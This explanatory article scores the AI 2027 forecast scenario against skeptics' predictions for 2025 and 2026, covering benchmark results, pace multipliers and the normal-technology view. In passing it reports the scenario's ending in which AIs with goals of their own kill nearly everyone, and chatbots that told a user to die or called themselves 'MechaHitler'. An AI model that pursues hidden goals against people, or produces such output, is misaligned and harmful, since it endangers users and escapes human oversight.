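# How Skeptics' Forecasts Against AI 2027 Fared in 2025 and 2026

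## What did AI 2027 predict, and who disagreed?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. It is a forecast written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of AI research and become far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Other researchers and writers expected much slower change, and the events of 2025 and 2026 give a first chance to compare the two views.

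Four terms recur in the dispute. A model is a trained program, such as those behind ChatGPT, that takes in text or images and produces text, code or actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human help. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

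### The authors and their method

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and models that reason in written steps. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts of AI 2027 to make them readable, reviewed those predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He found some misses, including a wave of AI-made propaganda that never came, but thought the post read like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. That record is probably a large part of why people took AI 2027 seriously.

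The other authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts on computing power and security. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it out and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

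Supplements with numerical forecasts accompany the AI 2027 story. In August 2026, Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team made the computing forecasts early and used them directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast things would move afterwards, came late and mostly recorded reasoning the team already had. Moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The story therefore depends less on the timelines model than it appears to, so a mistake in the model does less damage to the story, but the model also gives it less support.

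The arithmetic still helps show where a date like 2027 comes from. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. In March 2025 the 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 250 hours, or about a month and a half of working time. That is a thousand times longer, or about ten doublings.

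At 4.5 months per doubling, the pair's central estimate, ten doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 29 months and end in August 2027. Jurkovic gave this possibility a 40% chance and Lifland 45%. The full model adds time for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts some for the help AI gives to its own development. Even without those adjustments, assuming that doubling times shrink brings the date forward by sixteen months. The required horizon is at least as uncertain, since Lifland's central guess for it was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

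### What the story describes for 2025 and 2026

In AI 2027's scenario, the public meets its first AI agents in mid-2025. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they bungle tasks in funny ways. The good ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and agents are not widely used. More specialized agents do better out of public view. Coding agents take instructions over workplace chat like an employee and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days. Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer one question.

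By late 2025, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centers, which will let it train a model with about a thousand times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It also finishes training Agent-1, a model it keeps in-house at first. Agent-1 is good at many things, especially helping with AI research.

AI 2027's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, starts to matter in early 2026. With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI, making a week and a half of progress each week. This figure counts only better methods, not gains from buying more chips. OpenBrain also releases Agent-1 to the public. The model knows almost every programming language and solves well-specified problems very quickly, but it is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing a video game it has never seen. AI 2027 compares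 it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and to gather its chips at one enormous site. China's best AI company is about six months behind OpenBrain. Late in the year, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much as the original. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. The stock market rises 30% over the year, and ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington.

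In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs automate coding by March 2027 and all AI research by August, and by December they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with AIs that do what people want.

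The authors were most confident about 2025 and 2026, the two years that can now be checked. For those years they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, once AI began to speed up its own development. When they graded their predictions in 2026, they found that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

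### The most likely year and the median

The name "AI 2027" has caused a lot of confusion. 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their median was a different figure, the date by which they gave a 50% chance that the predicted event would have happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, the median can fall years after the mode, as the invented numbers below show.

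| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode of this forecast is 2027, since no other year is more likely. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Someone who holds this forecast can therefore consider 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at nearly three to one against arrival by the end of 2027.

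The actual forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. After Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for factors outside their models, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. That range extends four years before the median and more than twenty after it. Jurkovic's median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom the pair consulted, arrived at 2033.

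AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives April 2025 median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander admitted at the launch that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine.

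The group later complained, fairly, that newspapers had exaggerated its change of mind by comparing its old modal year with its new medians. But the front page calls the story the authors' "best guess", and the note there explaining that 2027 was only the modal year dates from November 2025. A critic who said in April 2025 that AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027 was agreeing with Kokotajlo. To contradict him, a critic had to dispute the predicted pace of progress in 2025 and 2026, dispute the feedback loop that follows, or give a much later median.

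### Four groups of critics

**Slow diffusion.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations need a long time to turn new capabilities into products and reorganize their work around them. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published twelve days after AI 2027 appeared. They expect AI to advance far beyond its 2025 level but reject the idea of a sudden takeoff.

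In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project wrote that its biggest disagreement with *AI as Normal Technology* was about a loop of AI improving AI, which it expected to begin within two to ten years. The two teams later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI 2027 team said it expected progress to be continuous and to accelerate rapidly around the time AIs automate AI research. The two views overlap quite a lot before that point. For instance, slow adoption in 2025 is consistent with both.

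**Limits of deep learning.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, will not by itself produce reliable intelligence. He expects errors and invented facts to persist in agents because they are built on the same models, so he expects general intelligence to arrive years if not decades later than AI 2027 predicts. His reply is the most direct of the four. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus accepted the prediction of stumbling agents in mid-2025 but seriously doubted that any company would have agents "great" at AI research by the end of that year. He was less sure about the longer run, and would not promise that AGI was more than ten years away.

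**Some critics expect agents to plateau or stay unreliable.** They expect agents to remain impressive in demonstrations but too error-prone, or too limited in the length of task they can manage, to do a person's job. The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that the "year of agents" was more likely to take a decade. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or an intern one would hire. Willison, who had accepted only the day before that 2025 was the year of agents, defines "agent" differently, so the two could both be right about the same software.

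**Critics with long timelines** expect AI to match people at everything eventually, but later than AI 2027 predicts. They think AI still lacks important abilities that will take time to build. Ege Erdil told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with Erdil to automate all work, expected this about five years earlier. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained about one major ability every three years, while computing power was growing at a rate that could not last much longer. Both men expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, but they think an "intelligence explosion" is the wrong way to picture how that will happen.

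The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, holds views much closer to the authors'. Patel (2025) argued in June that models cannot learn on the job as a human employee does, and gave even odds that they would be able to by 2032. He also gave even odds that an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. Kokotajlo replied underneath that their timelines "aren't that different". He gave even odds on that kind of flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expected superhuman coders to speed up the research that produces it. That expectation explains almost all of the four-year gap between them. Patel's 2032 is also only a year later than Lifland's median for AGI, though the milestones differ.

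Not everyone in these groups was responding to AI 2027. Erdil argued for long timelines in a podcast debate with his colleague Matthew Barnett, released on 28 March 2025, six days before the story came out (Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*). Karpathy was responding to industry talk about agents. Patel, in his doubts about computer use, was responding to two Anthropic researchers who had told him to expect reliable agents by the end of 2026. Any conflict between such statements and AI 2027 is only implied, and its strength depends on the wording. For example, a claim that agents will not replace employees in 2025 is consistent with AI 2027, because they don't replace employees that year in the story.

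## How can the two sides be scored, and how did AI 2027 itself do?

Anyone can score a forecast if it has a date, an outcome that outsiders can observe, and wording fixed in advance. For example, AI 2027 predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made of real bugs from open-source software, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the prediction was wrong.

Most cases are messier, because real events often resemble a forecast without matching it. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs in May 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused some government demands. The politics are similar, but the target and the date differ, so a reader can call it a hit or a miss. The forecaster at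 FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress than the AI 2027 team did, admitted that a story is hard to grade for accuracy.

Careful wording makes forecasts easier to score, but it doesn't always settle the result. The team predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as the one in which Google's Gemini told a user to die, and a footnote limited this to behavior that users had not encouraged. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because users prompted it and partly on its own. The team left open whether this incident counts.

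A scorable claim is open until its date passes, and then it is resolved. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a skeptical programmer predicted that AI would not be making 2025-quality video games in a single month by July 2027, a claim that is still open. Another prediction on the same list, that language models will still be "very stupid", cannot be tested until someone defines a test for stupidity. Some open claims will stay open for years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" is in use within a decade, but no event of 2025 or 2026 could settle that.

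The AI 2027 team took more risks of this kind than most of its critics. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and put numbers in theirs. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a website run by one person in Hamburg, lists 53 predictions from the story. Many critics instead offer a framework, such as the comparison with electricity, which implies that some futures are unlikely but gives no figure for December 2025. If we only counted errors, a critic who never gave a number would have a perfect record, so we give critics no credit for avoiding predictions. A correct prediction in AI 2027 also counts against a critic only if that critic expected something else. For instance, the team predicted that AI companies would train models on a written document of goals and rules, but companies already did so in April 2025, and the team itself called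 this prediction easy.

### Two ways to keep score

The usual measure for forecasts that come with a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 60% scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36 respectively. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster with a higher average than that did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything.

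One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose a skeptic gives 10%, and an enthusiast 60%, to each of a long list of events. The skeptic gets the better average score if fewer than 35% of the events happen, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The skeptic will still get a poor score of 0.81 on each event that does happen.

The Brier score doesn't work for the AI 2027 story, because the story describes a single path and gives no probabilities for its events. The AI Futures Project uses a pace multiplier instead. It takes the value a quantity has reached in reality, finds when the quantity reaches that value in the story, and divides the time this took in the story by the time it took in reality. If 12 months of progress in the story took 18 months in reality, the multiplier is 12/18, or 0.67.

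OpenAI's market valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and $500 billion in October 2025. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025. Growth that was forecast to take about two and a half months therefore took about six, or roughly 40% of the forecast pace. The authors calculated 44%.

A multiplier of 0.67 measures how late events are relative to the story, on the assumption that the world is following the same path. It does not mean that two thirds of the predictions came true.

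### The authors' grade for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the story with events up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of combining the categories of predictions gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably preferred the lower figure, even though it made their own forecast look worse, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

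SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but it rose by 2.5. At the end of the year it was still only 81%. Computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the size of training runs. The team's best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but company secrecy makes this very uncertain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

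AI 2027's score on time horizons depends on what counts as its prediction. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the team's April 2025 model, chosen from the paths that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew 0.66 times as fast as in the team's published graph, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve. The model's path is the better test of the team's reasoning, but 0.66 is the fairer grade if forecasts are scored on wording fixed in advance, because the graph is what readers saw in April 2025.

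Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. As predicted, these agents struggled to attract many users, while use of coding agents grew quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than in the story, but they didn't see much work being assigned through workplace chat. AI 2027 also overstated the leading company's advantage. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas they estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

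These judgments are more subjective than the numbers. The authors wrote that AI's ability to help with bioweapons seemed on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter level, which is a much weaker statement. Another reader noted that companies now release their best coding agents very soon after building them, while in the scenario OpenBrain keeps Agent-1 to itself for a time. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

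### Why the grade rose in 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that put the pace at about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which metrics were included and how they were combined.

Some of this rise may come from a change in what the AI Futures Project counted. It dropped older predictions from the August grade, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025. That is defensible, because a target missed a year ago is poor evidence about the current pace. But it also removed the SWE-bench miss and some computing forecasts that had been doing well. The February and August figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of acceleration.

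The worst miss in August was public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The authors had tied this prediction to one survey, which showed no change. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that people who follow AI closely meet an unusual sample of the public, and that the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions. The reader had a point, and forecasters who look for a new measure after seeing the result are no longer testing the original forecast. A better reason to leave the survey out of a timelines estimate, also raised in that discussion, is that public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. Leaving it out would raise the estimated pace again.

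Among the qualitative predictions, the group thought the early-2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate, but the predictions for the middle of the year were more of a miss. As far as it could tell, China had not merged its AI projects. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security, which is supposed to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees.

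### How far to trust the grades

The AI 2027 team chose the metrics, estimated some of the values and decided how to weight them. Outsiders' checks have weaknesses too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the story was running about one month late, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. That was too generous, because SWE-bench scores had still not reached 85% in December. Also, a one-month delay after only five months is a multiplier of 5/6, or 0.83, and even a firm skeptic would probably not have predicted a much larger gap so early.

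The scorecard in the *AI 2027 Tracker* shows how much depends on the choice of denominator.

| Status, spring 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The 27 predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total, 61% of those that can be tested so far, and 87% if we also leave out the "emerging" ones, where the evidence is still thin. The tracker isn't fully independent, because its maker uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one reference point. AI agents collect the evidence, and the maker approves each change of status.

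The tracker's results suggest that a single average hides a difference between predictions about capabilities, most of which were late, and predictions about security, several of which came true early. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. The tracker's maker matched this to Agent-2, a model that appears in the story in early 2027.

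In 2026, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, raised a more serious problem with averages. He argued that the most important part of the forecast is uplift, or how much AI speeds up its own development. AI 2027's own figure for uplift was only 17%. In Newman's view, the overall 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world.

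Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from a change in the starting point. The team's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high because AI 2027 came out before METR published its study of how AI affected programmers' speed, as the AI Futures Project had already explained in February. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for early 2025. They said uplift had grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower level. Newman added corrections to his article.

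A low start and slow growth lead to very different dates. If uplift grew at 17% of the story's pace, it would take until about 2035 to reach the level that the story gives for the start of 2027. If it grows at the story's pace but started eight or nine months late, it gets there in autumn 2027. So the authors were right to reject a literal reading of the 17%. But Newman's concern about the average still stands. Uplift matters most to the story but has the weakest evidence behind it. Lifland called the figure "more of an educated guess" because nobody can observe uplift directly.

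### What a pace of 65–75% means for the critics

The authors also use the multiplier to estimate when later events in the story would happen in reality. If the pace stays constant, an event dated D in the story happens at 2025.25 + (D − 2025.25) / pace, where 2025.25 is the start of April 2025. The table applies this formula to the automation of coding, which their calculation places at the start of 2027, and to superintelligence, which it places at the end of that year.

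| Steady pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 40% | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| 14% | Late 2037 | About 2045 |

These dates are rough. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

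The 40% row is close to the April 2025 medians of Lifland, one of AI 2027's main authors, which were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. A measured pace of 65–75% is slower than the scenario but faster than his medians. It is therefore odd to count the shortfall as a win for the critics, unless they were disputing only the literal dates.

Erdil's date of about 2045 for AI that can do any remote job would imply around 14% of AI 2027's pace if the scenario's events were all delayed proportionally, and the measured pace is about five times that. But Erdil never said that progress would slow down evenly. He and Besiroglu based their long timelines on the abilities AI still lacks and a coming slowdown in the growth of computing power, which are consistent with quick progress in 2025 and much slower progress later. The grades are therefore much stronger evidence against critics who expected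 AI to stall in 2025 or 2026 than against those who expected a later delay.

They are also weak evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up explosively, because the 2025 grade covers a period in which the story has hardly any such feedback. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. By November the group was much more confident, after METR's estimates implied that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

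## What does the view of AI as a normal technology predict for the near term?

AI 2027's grade so far depends mostly on what models can do and how much companies spend on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such measures are a poor guide to when AI will change the economy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they objected to treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They tried to describe the median outcome but attached no probabilities to it, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast. They did try to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

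### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from research on how earlier technologies spread. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion begins when individuals start using the products and continues as organizations and laws change to make better use of them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

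| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of uplift | Products have to be reliable, and the last problems are the hardest |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
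| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A breakthrough at one stage doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Factories had to reorganize to benefit from electricity, for example, and air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only as fast as people put it to use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life*, recalled that Waymo's driverless cars once crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Engineers are unlikely to find a fault like that without putting cars on real streets. The need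 for real-world use matters for the dispute with AI 2027 because it limits AI's capability as well as its impact. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no company can build an AI that does everything people do entirely inside its own data centers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people overestimate how far AI has already spread. A survey they cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. The survey's estimate of the gain in labor productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of use saved about a quarter of an hour. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a PC cost far more and that its owners may have used it much more.

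*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply to the essay, disputes the comparison and argues that AI is more like social media, search or the smartphone, which took off within years. That seems right for personal use, where someone only has to change a habit, but less convincing for a hospital or a bank, which has to change its procedures and satisfy a regulator. The reply partly concedes this, saying that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. The deeper objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than AI, and that a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike any before it.

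### Why high scores don't make useful products

AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what people want to know. Narayanan distinguishes summarizing, translating and searching legal documents from crafting arguments and interpreting the law. An exam score doesn't show whether AI can craft arguments or interpret the law for a real client.

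Even a realistic test may not show whether an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent scores 70%. It may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task. Then it will complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), and someone has to check all its work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

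Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread more slowly in medicine and other safety-critical fields because errors there do more harm. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* notes in its account of the essay that many systems in such fields still use decades-old statistical methods. It gives the example of a poorly performing tool that Epic, a hospital software company, made to predict sepsis. Doctors also face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. A majority of American doctors said they used AI in 2024, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

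### How people are supposed to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by changing what they do at work. Machines now do far more physical work than all humans combined, and many people operate machines instead of lifting things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift in mental work, with more and more of each job spent telling AI what to do and checking the results.

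This would fail if people had nothing useful to add. In chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice, because people calculate too slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. Medical research, for example, is held up by missing knowledge, which takes time to collect. In other tasks, they think trained people with good tools already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

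Proponents of this view also say that AI makes people more capable, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by definition, since it credits every improvement in AI to the human side. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, defended teams of humans and computers in chess for years, but the paper says the human had become useless by about 2013. It also says that humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and that speed was not what held them back.

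These examples show that human performance can look like a natural limit when it isn't one. The claim can still be tested by comparing a person using AI with the same AI working alone. If the person makes no difference, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about that task.

### Which claims can events test?

The table sorts the main claims by whether they concern what AI can do or what happens in society. "Dated" claims have a deadline, while "directional" claims have none but can still be supported or undermined by events.

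| Claim | About | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025" | Impact | Dated |
| Diffusion takes "decades, not years" | Impact | Directional |
| A growing share of work will be "AI control" | Impact | Directional |
| AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events | Capability | Directional |
| Nor at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" | Capability | Directional |
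| AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement | Capability | Directional |
| Humans will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years | Capability | Dated, but far too late to help |
| Superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized" | Capability | Untestable |
| People should remain in control of AI | Recommendation | Untestable |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the claim about 2027 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they recount how they answer the AI 2027 team's questions. The claim gives a date but no way to measure whether it came true. It clearly conflicts with what AI 2027 describes for December 2027, when AIs surpass the best humans at everything, but much less with what it describes for 2026, when most people still live and work as before.

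The table omits another dated test because the source is second-hand. According to a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This is the most useful of the tests because it specifies a product and a deadline, although people could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

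The forecasting claim sets a high bar for AI by comparing it with trained people, preferably in teams and using simple software. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, tried two AI forecasters on one question. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, answered 5–10%. That is a good result for a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. But agreement with one human doesn't show that AI forecasts better, and the question won't resolve until 2040.

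Forecasting may also have little room to improve in some fields. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander pointed out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. Elections and wars aren't designed to be even, so a limit on sports forecasting wouldn't imply a similar limit in geopolitics.

The claim about persuasion looks weaker than it did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had strong incentives to win. This counts against the idea that human experts were already near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't refute the prediction itself, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests.

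Some of the essay's remarks about software have not held up well. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this had never been close to true of product development, and gave the example of social media feeds, which still needed perhaps a million lines of manual code around the model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this has already been falsified, because AI now writes such code and wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reply is right that the code no longer has to be written by hand, but the code still has to exist and someone has to decide what it should do, which is the part of the argument that matters more for diffusion.

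### Why GPT-5 was not evidence for them

Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They predict that AI's effects will be slow because organizations and habits change slowly, even if models keep improving rapidly. A disappointing model therefore doesn't support their thesis, and they said a breakthrough the next day wouldn't weaken it.

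Narayanan and Kapoor even considered GPT-5 a success, because it chose automatically when to use a slower "thinking" model and use of these models went up. Before GPT-5, almost a year after OpenAI first released thinking models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which is putting a new ability into a product, from diffusion, which begins only when people use it in earnest.

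Their argument is mostly right but goes a little too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disappointing release had a 20% chance if AI 2027 was right, 40% if AI was a normal technology and 80% if progress was stalling. The disappointment would then favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view over Kokotajlo's, but it would favor the view that progress was stalling even more. By the same reasoning, a run of breakthroughs should count somewhat against the normal-technology view, especially if companies achieved them without the real-world feedback that the essay considers necessary.

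### What both sides signed

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, the others revised it, and Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for AI 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor signed for the normal-technology view.

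The statement has eleven points. The earlier ones contain the forecasts, and most of the later ones concern policy, such as requiring transparency from AI companies, keeping AI away from critical systems and watching for a secret intelligence explosion. In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and working with others, but faster and more cheaply.

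| Subject | What both sides expect | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Routine tasks | AI may still fail at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | The AI 2027 team expects a fix probably within ten years, the others much later |
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 on one side, no time soon on the other |
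| AI before strong AGI | Mostly a tool, spreading gradually | How long this period lasts |
| AI research | Partial automation speeds it up, but not dramatically | Whether full automation causes an explosion |

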